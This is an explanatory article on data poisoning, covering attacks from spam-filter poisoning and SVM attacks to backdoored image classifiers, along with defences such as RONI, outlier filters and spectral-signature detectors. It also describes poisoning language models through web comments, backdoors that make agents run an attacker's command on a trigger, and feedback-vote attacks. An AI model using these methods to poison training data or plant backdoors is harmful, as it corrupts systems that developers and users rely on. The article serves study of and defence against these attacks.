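# Data poisoning and the defences against it: how each side has escalated, and who can afford to keep up

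## What data poisoning is and where defenders can act

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine-learning model's training examples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that standard learning procedures then "inadvertently optimize an adversarial objective", so no step of the training has to malfunction. Researchers first studied such attacks in the 2000s on security tools such as spam filters, later on image classifiers, and more recently on language models, which developers train on text from the public web. Defenders have responded by filtering data, making training methods more robust and testing the finished model, and attackers have redesigned their poison to get past these defences. Both sides have to pay for this work, so who is winning depends partly on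 who can afford to continue.

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program computes how far the model's output is from the desired output for each example, a number called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. For a spam filter, the examples are emails labelled "spam" or "legitimate". For a language model, they are passages of text, and the desired output is the next word or piece of a word. Everything a spam filter learns about spam comes from its examples, so anyone who supplies one has a little influence over the result.

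A single training example usually has very little influence on a model, and honest mistakes in the data tend to push the model in different directions. An attacker can choose examples with unusually large influence, or many that all push the same way. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that one poisoned example can in some cases change a naively trained model by an arbitrary amount. They also point out that security engineers normally draw a boundary between the system and the outside world, but the most important ingredient in machine learning, the training data, comes from outside that boundary.

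### Who can insert data, stage by stage

Building a language model involves collecting and curating text, pretraining, post-training and release. Different people have the opportunity to tamper with the data or the model at each stage.

Collection is the most exposed stage. Anthropic (2026), in its public summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5, says it collected crawled data from March 2024 to July 2026 and that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". Anyone who publishes a web page or comments on someone else's might therefore get text into the training data. For two related models, Anthropic's system card also lists public and private datasets and synthetic text from other models. Datasets are a less obvious route for attackers, because some publishers distribute them as lists of web addresses. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy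 of attacks on machine learning, warns that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content.

During curation, the developer extracts plain text from the pages, removes duplicates and filters for language and quality. Outsiders have no direct control over this process and can only write text that is likely to survive it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how often simulated comments survived the whole process. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found a comment system on 3.4% of them, a share that depends on the sites' owners. Plain-text extraction, which depends on whoever runs the crawler and its tools, preserved 71.9% of the comments inserted there. The developer's filters then let through 5.5% of the pages concerned.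 Multiplying these rates gives an attempted insertion about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data.

That is small but not negligible, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus whose filters Graf and colleagues used. The estimate rests on one openly documented set of filters, and on comments pasted into stored copies of pages rather than posted to live sites, so the rate at a commercial laboratory could be quite different. The same analysis found that text in automated advertisements almost never reaches a model by this route, because the plain text that crawlers save doesn't include the advertisement's content.

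Outsiders gain no new opportunity during pretraining, the long first run over this very large collection, because the collection is fixed by then. An insider or the supplier of a software component can still tamper with the training itself. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this model poisoning and reserve "data poisoning" for attacks that change only the training data. The distinction matters because a model poisoner can rewrite the loss function and hand over a finished model, whereas a data poisoner has to work through a procedure that somebody else runs.

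Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent, using far smaller collections of example answers, human comparisons between answers, and tasks with checkable results. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this data as usually privately curated and safe. That is probably right for most of it, but developers sometimes recruit large numbers of people to write or rank answers, as NIST notes, and some also train on ordinary users' reactions. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user with no special access could change a feedback-trained model for everybody, using only prompts and up or down votes. The user gets the model to produce a range of answers, some of them false by chance, and votes for the false ones. The researchers used this method to plant invented facts and made-up financial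 news, and to make the model write less secure code.

The influence of such votes depends on the weight the developer gives them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat system in production, reports that models of user approval were unsuitable as a direct training target. For instance, users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common. The developers kept the signal only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers. They were concerned about ordinary bias, but this decision presumably also limits what a malicious voter can do.

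Systems that keep learning can still be poisoned after release. Other developers may adapt the released model with their own data, and users' behaviour can become training data for the next version. In the real incidents that NIST lists, attackers wrote their poison after the first release and relied on the system updating itself. Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours of contact with users, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter.

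### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

An availability attack, in NIST's terminology, aims to make the model worse at everything. It is comparatively easy to notice because the damage appears in the accuracy figures that developers already monitor. A targeted attack changes the model's output on only a few chosen inputs, so average accuracy hardly changes. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, so tests on ordinary inputs won't reveal it unless some happen to contain that feature. Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended. For a backdoor, the test inputs contain the trigger, and a careful experimenter also reports how the model performs without it.

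These categories come from work on classifiers and fit language models only loosely. An attacker who wants a chatbot to prefer one car maker over another is targeting a whole topic, which is much broader than a handful of inputs but much narrower than general accuracy.

Judging any result requires its threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do, knows and wants. The attacker's budget is either a poison count, the number of poisoned examples, or a poison rate, their share of the training data. An attack that needs a fixed rate takes proportionally more poison as the corpus grows, but one that needs a fixed count does not. Graf and colleagues cite experiments in which 250 documents were enough regardless of the model's size. Threat models also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. Clean-label poison, whose labels look correct to a human reviewer, suits an attacker who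 can submit files but cannot control how others label them.

Two threat models show how widely such assumptions can differ. The attacker in Hu and colleagues is an outsider who can insert text at random positions in the pretraining corpus, amounting to at most 0.1% of it, and who doesn't know the model's design, the rest of the data or anything about the later training. This attacker wants to plant a backdoor that makes the deployed agent carry out the attacker's command when the trigger appears and behave normally otherwise. The attacker in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) wants a classifier to make more mistakes in general. That attacker can add at most 3% poisoned data, but knows the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test set.

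Koh and colleagues admit that the second attacker is unrealistic, but they want defences that hold even against someone that well informed, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. An attack that works for a poorly informed outsider is evidence of practical danger, but a defence that stops only such an outsider may have worked just because the attacker knew so little.

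### Four places to act

A defender's options depend on the stage of the pipeline. During collection, defenders can use provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from, who changed it and when. For example, a dataset's publisher can release a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes) for every item, so that anyone who downloads the data later can check it. This detects pages that were replaced after the publisher saw them, but not poison that was already there.

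Filtering, which older papers call sanitization, removes suspect examples before training. It works best when there is enough poison to stand out, and NIST describes how attackers must therefore trade success against the risk of detection. The filters in the comment study, which were not designed to detect poison, score whole documents for quality, so a hostile comment under a well-written article benefits from the article's score.

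Robust training leaves suspect examples in the data and limits how much a few of them can change the model, for instance by training many models on separate slices of the data and combining their predictions by vote. Some of these methods come with a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples are poisoned. They tend to lower accuracy, require more computation, or both.

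In the last stage, the model audit, the defender tests the trained model for hidden behaviour by examining its outputs or internal activity. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), defences at this stage typically assume full access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. They can catch what every earlier stage missed, but by then the developer has paid for the training run.

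### The contest as a min-max problem

The same contest has a compact mathematical form. Let $C$ be the clean data and $P$ the poison, at most $k$ examples of it. Let $A$ be the defender's whole procedure, filter and training together, which turns a body of data into a model. Let $L$ measure the harm from that model, such as its error rate or the attack success rate. The defender is looking for

$$\min_{A}\;\max_{|P|\le k}\;L\big(A(C\cup P)\big)$$

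The defender first picks a procedure, and the attacker, who knows it, then picks the most damaging poison it allows. A defence should therefore be judged by how well it performs against that poison. Testing it against a weaker one gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do.

The inner maximisation is usually too hard to solve exactly. For simple classifiers behind a fixed filter, Steinhardt and colleagues derived an approximate upper bound on the loss and a concrete attack that often comes close to it. The bound holds only if the model does about as well on new data as on its training data and the filter removes little that matters from the clean examples.

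Suppose a model has one parameter, the average of a list of numbers, and 1,000 genuine values average 0. An attacker who adds 10 values of 50 moves the average to about 0.50 (500 / 1,010). Ten values of 5,000 would move it to about 50. Without a defence, the attacker can move the average as far as they like by choosing larger values.

The defender now discards everything further than 3 from zero, which removes the values of 50 and stops the old attack. An attacker who knows the cut-off submits 10 values of 3 instead. All of them pass, and the average moves to 30/1,010, or about 0.03. The filter limits how far each poisoned value can move the average, so getting back to 0.50 would take about 198 poisoned values instead of 10.

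Tightening the cut-off further would discard more genuine values too. If genuine values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a cut-off at 3 discards about 3 in 1,000 of them, and a cut-off at 1 discards about 317. Robust training would correspond to replacing the average with the median, the middle value of the sorted list. Ten added values, however large, shift the middle by only five places, which changes the median by about 0.01 for the same bell curve.

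The ten values of 3 are an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it must pass. In the formula, the attacker tries to solve the inner maximisation for the procedure actually in use. The values of 50 suited a defender with no filter, a weakness shared by many published attacks. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters in their experiments. They then added each filter to the attacker's problem as a constraint and searched for the most harmful poison that would still pass. With the filters in place, adding 3% poison raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%.

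The worked example makes the defender's job easier by assuming that the defender already knows the genuine values centre on 0. Suppose instead that the filter discards everything further than 3 from the average of all 1,010 values it receives. One poisoned value of 10,000 raises that average to about 10. The filter then discards the 10,000 and all the genuine values near 0, but keeps the attacker's other nine values, placed at 13, so the final average is 13. Any real defender would notice the loss of 99% of the data, but subtler versions are possible, and Steinhardt and colleagues found that filters which estimate their centre from contaminated data can be much weaker than fixed ones.

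The formula also has the attacker move last. This fits a spammer who can test a working filter and try again. It fits less well when the poison is published first and cannot be recalled, as with artists who poison their own pictures, because the developer can choose a procedure after seeing the poison.

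## Spam filters and outlier removal, 2004–2018

Spam filters were among the first learning systems that anyone had a commercial reason to corrupt. A Bayesian filter scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the words in a new message. It keeps learning as spammers change their wording. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008) recalls that filter developers had expected this continued learning to save them from a "cat and mouse game" with spammers, but it did not.

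Spammers began padding their messages with innocent words. Graham-Cumming presented two tests of this trick on the POPFile filter at a conference in 2004, and describes them in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). In one test, the filter delivered only 0.04% of the messages padded with random words. In the other, the sender used a remote image in each message to detect whether it had arrived, and trained a second Bayesian filter on the results to identify which words had helped. Sending 10,000 messages to a single user produced a short list of words that could get spam through, though disabling remote images defeats the method.

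The padding in these tests only helps a message past an already trained filter, which researchers now call evasion, though people often call it poisoning. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an attacker who alters messages, and worked out the classifier's best strategy against an attacker who also plays optimally. Later work on poisoning also used a game, but let the attacker alter the training data.

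Padding spam with innocent words poisons a filter that trains on the padded messages. The filter learns to treat those words as evidence of spam and starts to reject legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming cites a 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test data. The share of rejected messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

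Graham-Cumming also tried the opposite, flooding a filter with one-word spam messages to dilute the scores of all genuine spam words. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real, but either impractical or possible to defeat. He also noticed that companies selling Bayesian filters tended to say poisoning had little effect, while their competitors said it worked.

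### Making ordinary words look like spam

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) described an attack that needed far fewer resources. It targeted SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and the victim correctly labels every attack email as spam. The emails contain as many ordinary words as possible, taken from a dictionary or online newsgroups.

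The scoring rule explains why this works. Let $s(w)$ be the share of the spam emails in the training data that contain the word $w$, and $h(w)$ the share of the legitimate emails that contain it. Before some smoothing, the word's spam score is

$$\frac{s(w)}{s(w)+h(w)}$$

Suppose the training data has 5,000 emails of each kind, and a technical term appears in 10 legitimate emails and no spam. Its spam score is 0. If 101 attack emails all contain the term, its score rises to 0.91. The same emails raise the score of a common word, one that appears in 2,000 legitimate emails and 500 spam emails, only from 0.20 to 0.23. The attack therefore damages the filter mainly through less common words, which often identify a person's real correspondence.

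After 101 attack emails were added to 10,000 ordinary ones, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack emails made up only about 1% of the total, but they were extremely long. At 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length would presumably have stopped this version of the attack, although Nelson and colleagues think an attacker could adapt to such checks.

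In a targeted version of the attack, the attacker wants to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing words likely to appear in it. In a test with 300 attack emails and a 5,000-message inbox, guessing 30% of the words correctly was enough to change the classification of 60% of the target messages. The test used only 20 targets, so the exact figure of 60% is not very reliable.

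### Testing every message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called "reject on negative impact", or RONI. To test a message, the defender trains one filter on 20 emails from the existing training pool and another on the same 20 plus the new message. Both filters then classify 50 other emails. The defender repeats this with five random samples and discards the message if including it causes too many extra mistakes on average.

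In a small experiment, RONI caught every dictionary attack email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, and ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated the two. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) quotes the spam-filter developer Justin Mason as thinking the scheme might be worth implementing.

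Each candidate message requires five new training runs, even if the defender reuses the five filters trained without that message, so screening 10,000 messages takes 50,000 training runs and 2.5 million test classifications. This is practical when training means counting the words in 21 emails, but not when a single run takes hours.

Such small samples also make the damage visible, since one message among 21 is nearly 5% of the data. In a realistic training set of 10,000 messages, a single poisoned email would often have too small an effect to measure, even if the defender could retrain the whole filter to test each message. Several messages that are harmful only in combination might therefore pass when tested individually.

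RONI failed against the targeted attack because the attack harms only one future email, and the 50 emails used for testing may not include anything like it. The researchers also tried adjusting the filter's cut-off scores to compensate for poisoning. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but even with 1% poison the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", leaving the user to sort it.

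### Calculating the most harmful example

The dictionary attack relies on the way SpamBayes counts words. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how an attacker could calculate poisoned examples for a more sophisticated classifier, the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM fits a boundary that leaves a wide gap between two classes, while allowing some examples to fall on the wrong side. Only the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect its position, so a well-placed poisoned example can shift it considerably.

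The attack is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Let $x_c$ be the poisoned example, $y_c$ its fixed label and $D$ the clean training data. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{x_c}\;L_{\text{val}}\big(\hat\theta(x_c)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\hat\theta(x_c)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;L_{\text{train}}\big(\theta;\,D\cup\{(x_c,y_c)\}\big)$$

In the inner problem, the victim trains the model as usual, finding the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest training loss. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the example that makes the resulting model do worst on a separate validation set. Trying every possible example would mean retraining the model for each one.

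Biggio and colleagues avoided this search by using a property of SVMs. When the poisoned example moves slightly, the trained model usually changes smoothly, and a formula gives the direction and size of the change. The attacker can start with a copy of a real example, give it the wrong label, and repeatedly move it a short distance in the direction that increases the validation loss fastest. This finds a good poisoned example, though not necessarily the best one.

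They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images for each pair. In the runs they describe in detail, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, considerably more than mislabelling a real image did. In the attack on a classifier for 7s and 1s, the method gradually straightened the bottom of a mislabelled 7 until it looked more like a 1.

The setting favoured the attacker, who knew all the training data and faced no filter. The results varied a lot between runs because the data sets were small. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a later account of the same line of work, notes that such attacks can target classifiers that developers retrain on data collected during use.

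### Bounding the damage that can pass a filter

Steinhardt and colleagues derived an approximate limit on the damage any attack can do when a given filter is in place. Their reasoning is fairly simple if the filter is fixed in advance.

Let $C$ contain $n$ clean examples, let the attacker add $\epsilon n$ poisoned ones, and let $F$ be the set of examples that the filter accepts. For any model $\theta$, define

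$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\ell(\theta;x,y)\;+\;\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

The first term is the model's average loss $\ell$ on the clean data. The second is its loss on the worst single example the filter would accept, multiplied by the amount of poison. Together they give the highest total loss any accepted poison could cause for this model.

The defender will train a different model, the one with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. That total cannot exceed $U(\theta)$, and because losses are never negative, neither can the model's loss on the clean data alone. So if the defender can find even one model that does well on the clean data and reasonably well on everything the filter accepts, no poison can do much harm.

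To find a tight upper bound, the algorithm finds the accepted example that the current model gets most wrong, adjusts the model to reduce its loss on that example, and repeats. The bound is the lowest value of $U$ that it reaches. The examples collected along the way form an attack, and training on them shows how close the bound is to the damage an attacker can cause.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, a filter based on the true centre of each class. Even with 30% poison, their bounds guaranteed an error rate of at most 7% for a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, and at most 10% for one that told dogs from fish. No attack they tried raised the error above 4%. By contrast, 3% poison raised the error of a classifier of IMDB film reviews from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review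 was positive, which gave the attacker many ways to construct harmful examples within the filter's limits.

The digit classifier lost most of its protection when the filter had to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data, the weakness shown earlier with averages. Error rose to 40% with 30% poison, but the classifier was still safe with 5% or less.

The bound applies only to models with a convex loss function, which means that training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. This excludes neural networks. Calculating the bound also requires clean data, so a developer can use it to compare filters at the design stage but not to guarantee that a deployed model is safe. The bound limits the average loss, whereas some later methods certify individual predictions.

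### Why clustered poison looks normal

Koh and colleagues then designed poison to pass five common filters, each set to discard the most unusual 5% of each class. Two filters measure how far an example is from the centre of its class, one in all directions and the other only along the line between the centres of the two classes. A third trains a model on all the data and discards the examples it fits badly. The fourth discards examples that are far from their nearest neighbours, and the fifth discards those that don't fit the main patterns of variation in the data.

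On the IMDB reviews, 3% poison raised error from 12% to 29%, a slightly smaller rise than for the spam classifier. The 2017 attack had raised error to 23% with the same amount of poison, but the figures aren't directly comparable because that attack had to pass a filter that used the true class centres.

Much of the attack's success came from putting the poisoned examples close together. The nearest-neighbour filter, for instance, measures the distance from each example to its fifth-nearest neighbour. It discards a single strange email because that email is far from everything else, but it accepts ten nearly identical strange emails because they are close to one another, even if no legitimate email is near them. For the spam data, 3% poison was about 124 emails, more than enough for a cluster.

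Clustering also helps the attacker get past two of the other filters. A model that learns to fit one of the clustered examples fits them all, so training is more likely to fit the cluster than a single outlier. The filter that looks for badly fitted examples then does not flag them. A large enough cluster can also become one of the main patterns of variation that the pattern-based filter treats as normal.

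The filters based on class centres are harder to fool this way, because 3% poison barely moves the centres. Against these filters, the attackers relied on the adaptive method described earlier.

Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class SVMs behind a suitable fixed filter, an attacker who can produce a model with many scattered poisoned examples can produce the same model with the same amount of poison or less, concentrated at just two points, one in each class. This also reduces the computation needed, since the attacker has to optimise only two examples instead of 124. Removing exact duplicates is a weak defence, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

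Outlier filters work well against independent errors, such as faulty measurements, which rarely resemble one another, but an attacker can make all the errors similar. Some later detectors for neural networks treated clusters in the internal representations as a possible sign of poisoning.

Koh and colleagues found the original version of the attack too slow to run on the IMDB data. Their faster versions first choose a target model that makes many mistakes on test data but has low training loss, then look for poison that would lead the victim's training to that model. Since the target model can fit the poison well, discarding the examples with the highest loss after training doesn't necessarily help.

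Researchers also found that stronger regularisation, an obvious precaution because it discourages a model from depending too heavily on any one example, could make the model more vulnerable. The penalty left the model with less capacity to fit the few poisoned examples without changing its predictions elsewhere.

Outlier filters can still be useful despite these results. The slower attack hardly affected the classifier of 1s and 7s, which agrees with the earlier bound, and raised error on the dogs and fish from 1% to only 8%. The poison for the text classifiers consisted of word counts, and an email with those counts might look like nonsense to a person. The researchers also tested the five filters only separately, though poison designed to pass each of them would probably pass most combinations too.

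### Attempts to skew Gmail's filter

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's work against online abuse, reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried a cruder method, marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's classifier. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike the attacker in the SpamBayes experiments, these groups controlled the labels as well as the messages.

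This is good evidence that attackers thought poisoning a major filter was worth the effort, but much weaker evidence that they succeeded, because Bursztein doesn't say how many accounts they used or whether more spam reached users. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system for tracking senders' reputations, so skewing one classifier would not necessarily have let the spam through.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. He also recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and releasing the new one only if it correctly handles a trusted set of normal messages and known attacks.

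The last two checks resemble RONI, but they test each new model instead of every message. They need no extra training runs if the developer was already going to retrain the filter, which makes them practical for a service of Gmail's size. However, they can't identify which messages caused a problem, and they could miss an attack on one person's mail if the trusted set and the sampled traffic contain nothing similar.

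## Backdoored image classifiers and the detectors built for them, 2017–2023

Most of the attacks on spam filters and SVMs raised the classifier's error rate, so an owner who kept checking accuracy had some chance of noticing them. Attacks on neural networks can be harder to notice, because a network often has enough spare capacity to learn an extra rule from an attacker without getting worse at its ordinary job. A neural network passes its input through many layers of simple units. An inner layer's output, called a representation, is a set of numbers that describes the input in terms the network has learned for itself.

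*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who pays another company to train a network, or downloads one, and accepts it if it does well on images the user has held back. A dishonest trainer copies some of the training images, adds a small mark to the copies and gives them the wrong label. The network learns the normal classes, but also learns to give marked images the wrong label.

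On handwritten digits, the backdoored networks assigned the attacker's chosen label to more than 99% of marked images, and in attacks on a single digit their error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Gu and colleagues then trained three networks to classify marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, and the networks did so for 90–94% of the marked signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87–90%, compared with 90% for a network without a backdoor. One of the three also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

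The user's accuracy test misses the backdoor because none of the held-back images carry the mark. Even if one image in 1,000 carried it, a perfect backdoor would lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Checking each class separately might have helped a little, since accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs dropped from 88% to 76% in one of the road-sign networks. But a user without a clean network for comparison would have had no reason to find 76% suspicious.

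The trainer in this scenario could change anything about the training, and sometimes adjusted its settings to make the attack work. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) showed that an attacker needs to control only the data. It repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and found that 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the data, were enough to plant a backdoor.

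### Poison with correct labels

The wrong labels were a weakness, because a person who looked at the poisoned images would see that the labels didn't match. Turner and colleagues tested how easily a reviewer could find the poisoned images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each fitted its label. The worst 300 included about 20 poisoned images, or one in 15, compared with one in 500 overall. A reviewer needs to recognise only a few to know that someone has tampered with the data.

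Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how to poison a network without wrong labels. Suppose an attacker wants the network to classify one particular photograph of a fish as a dog. The attacker slightly alters a picture of a dog so that the network's representation of it is close to that of the fish, while a person still sees an ordinary dog. A reviewer correctly labels the picture "dog". When the network learns to classify this picture as a dog, it tends to classify the fish as a dog too.

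The attack succeeded with a single poisoned image in all 1,099 trials, and accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. But the conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who knew the network's parameters. The victim also retrained only the network's last layer, which had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poisoned one.

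When the victim retrained all the layers, a single poisoned image no longer worked. Shafahi and colleagues examined one example, a frog altered in an attempt to make it resemble an aeroplane, and found that the early layers changed until the network represented it as a frog again. The attackers needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, to succeed about 60% of the time on one pair of classes. Each success rate came from only 30 trials.

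Turner and colleagues tried to create a backdoor using only correctly labelled images, but found that simply adding the trigger to such images hardly worked. Even when they marked a quarter of a class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network could already recognise a bird by its wings and beak, so it learned to rely little on the trigger. They therefore altered the images slightly to make them harder for a network to classify, while keeping them recognisable to a person. The network then relied on the trigger, and 75 such images gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes.

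Filters that discard examples the model fits poorly do little against this poison, because the trigger makes the poisoned images easy to classify. Their loss was similar to that of clean images throughout training, and often much lower.

Later attacks needed fewer advantages. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, presented an attack that didn't require knowledge of the victim's network. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes clean-label poison that works on networks trained from scratch. Geiping (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, showed that such poison also works on the full ImageNet data set, which is far larger than CIFAR-10. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, planted a backdoor in networks trained from scratch without including the trigger in the training data.

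These results are hard to compare. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) evaluated earlier attacks with a common set of tests and found that their success depended heavily on details of the experimental set-up, and that existing methods might not work in realistic conditions. A high reported success rate shows that an attack is possible, but is poor evidence of how often it would work on a network the attacker hadn't experimented with.

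### Spectral signatures

A reviewer may notice nothing wrong with a poisoned image if its label is correct and its trigger is inconspicuous. But the network still has to detect the trigger to act on it, and this can leave traces in its representations. Gu and colleagues found groups of units in their road-sign networks that responded only when the trigger was present.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a detector on this idea. Koh and colleagues had found that clustered poison can become one of the main patterns of variation in a data set, and so pass a filter that treats those patterns as normal. Tran and colleagues treated the strongest pattern within a class as suspicious instead. Their method has six steps:

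1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For every example with a given label, record the representation from one of the network's later layers.
3. Subtract the average representation of that class.
4. Find the direction in which the resulting points vary most.
5. Score each example by the square of its projection on that direction, and discard the examples with the highest scores.
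6. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

If $r_i$ is the representation of example $i$, $\bar r$ the class average and $v$ the direction of greatest variance (a vector of length 1), the score is

$$\tau_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Suppose ten images are labelled "bird", but only eight are birds and the other two are aeroplanes with a trigger. Suppose also that each image is represented by only two numbers, where the first describes some harmless difference between the images and the second responds to the trigger.

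| Images | Representation | After subtracting the average, (0, 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 birds | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 4 birds | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 1 marked aeroplane | (1, 5) | (1, 4) | 16 |
| 1 marked aeroplane | (−1, 5) | (−1, 4) | 16 |

The first number has a variance of 1, and the second has a variance of (8 × 1 + 2 × 16) / 10 = 4. The direction of greatest variance is therefore that of the second number, and the two aeroplanes get by far the highest scores. Tran and colleagues discard one and a half times as many examples as they expect to be poisoned, so here they would discard both aeroplanes and one bird.

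If the trigger produces a value of 2 instead of 5, the second number's variance falls to 0.64, below that of the first. The detector then scores the images along the harmless direction, where all ten get a score of 1, so it cannot tell the poisoned images from the clean ones. In this example, the detector finds the trigger only if it produces a value above 2.5. If only 1% of the images were poisoned, the value would have to exceed 10, because a few examples add little to the variance unless they are far from the rest.

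Tran and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let $\epsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average representations of clean and poisoned examples, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The method separates nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean examples if

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\epsilon}$$

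The detector is guaranteed to succeed if the averages are at least about 11σ apart at 5% poison, or about 24σ apart at 1%. It may succeed with smaller gaps, but the condition shows why attackers benefit from using little poison.

Tran and colleagues report 16 main tests of the detector on CIFAR-10, with poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. The detector removed all the poisoned images in nine tests. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250, presumably too few for the network to learn the trigger, because the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2% after retraining. A network trained on clean data makes the same mistake 1.2% of the time. The same analysis didn't work when applied directly to the pixels, so the defender has to train a network before filtering the data.

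That makes two training runs instead of one, far fewer than RONI would need for a data set of this size. The method also discards a lot of clean data. A defender who expects 250 poisoned images but doesn't know which class they are in must discard 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

The attacks in those tests used wrong labels and visible triggers. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger, and reports that the detector did much worse against them. The test gave the detector an unrealistic advantage by specifying which class was poisoned. Of the 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the detector was allowed to flag 135. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and about half of them for one pair.

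### Activation clustering, SPECTRE and Neural Cleanse

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also looked at representations. A backdoored network may label both a real bird and a marked aeroplane "bird", but for different reasons, and Chen and colleagues assumed that this difference would be visible in the network's last hidden layer. Their method compresses the representations of each class to fewer dimensions, then sorts them into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm.

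*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that k-means always produces two groups, whether or not anyone has poisoned the data. The defender therefore needs a further test to decide whether the groups are suspiciously distinct. According to the same overview, the groups do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

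SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues published in 2021, is meant to strengthen a faint spectral signature. In the worked example, the trigger became invisible when harmless differences between pictures were larger than the differences the trigger caused. SPECTRE estimates how clean examples vary, using statistical methods that a minority of poisoned examples cannot distort much, and rescales the representations so that this variation no longer dominates. It relies on the defender being able to estimate the clean variation from contaminated data, and on poisoned examples still differing from clean ones after the rescaling.

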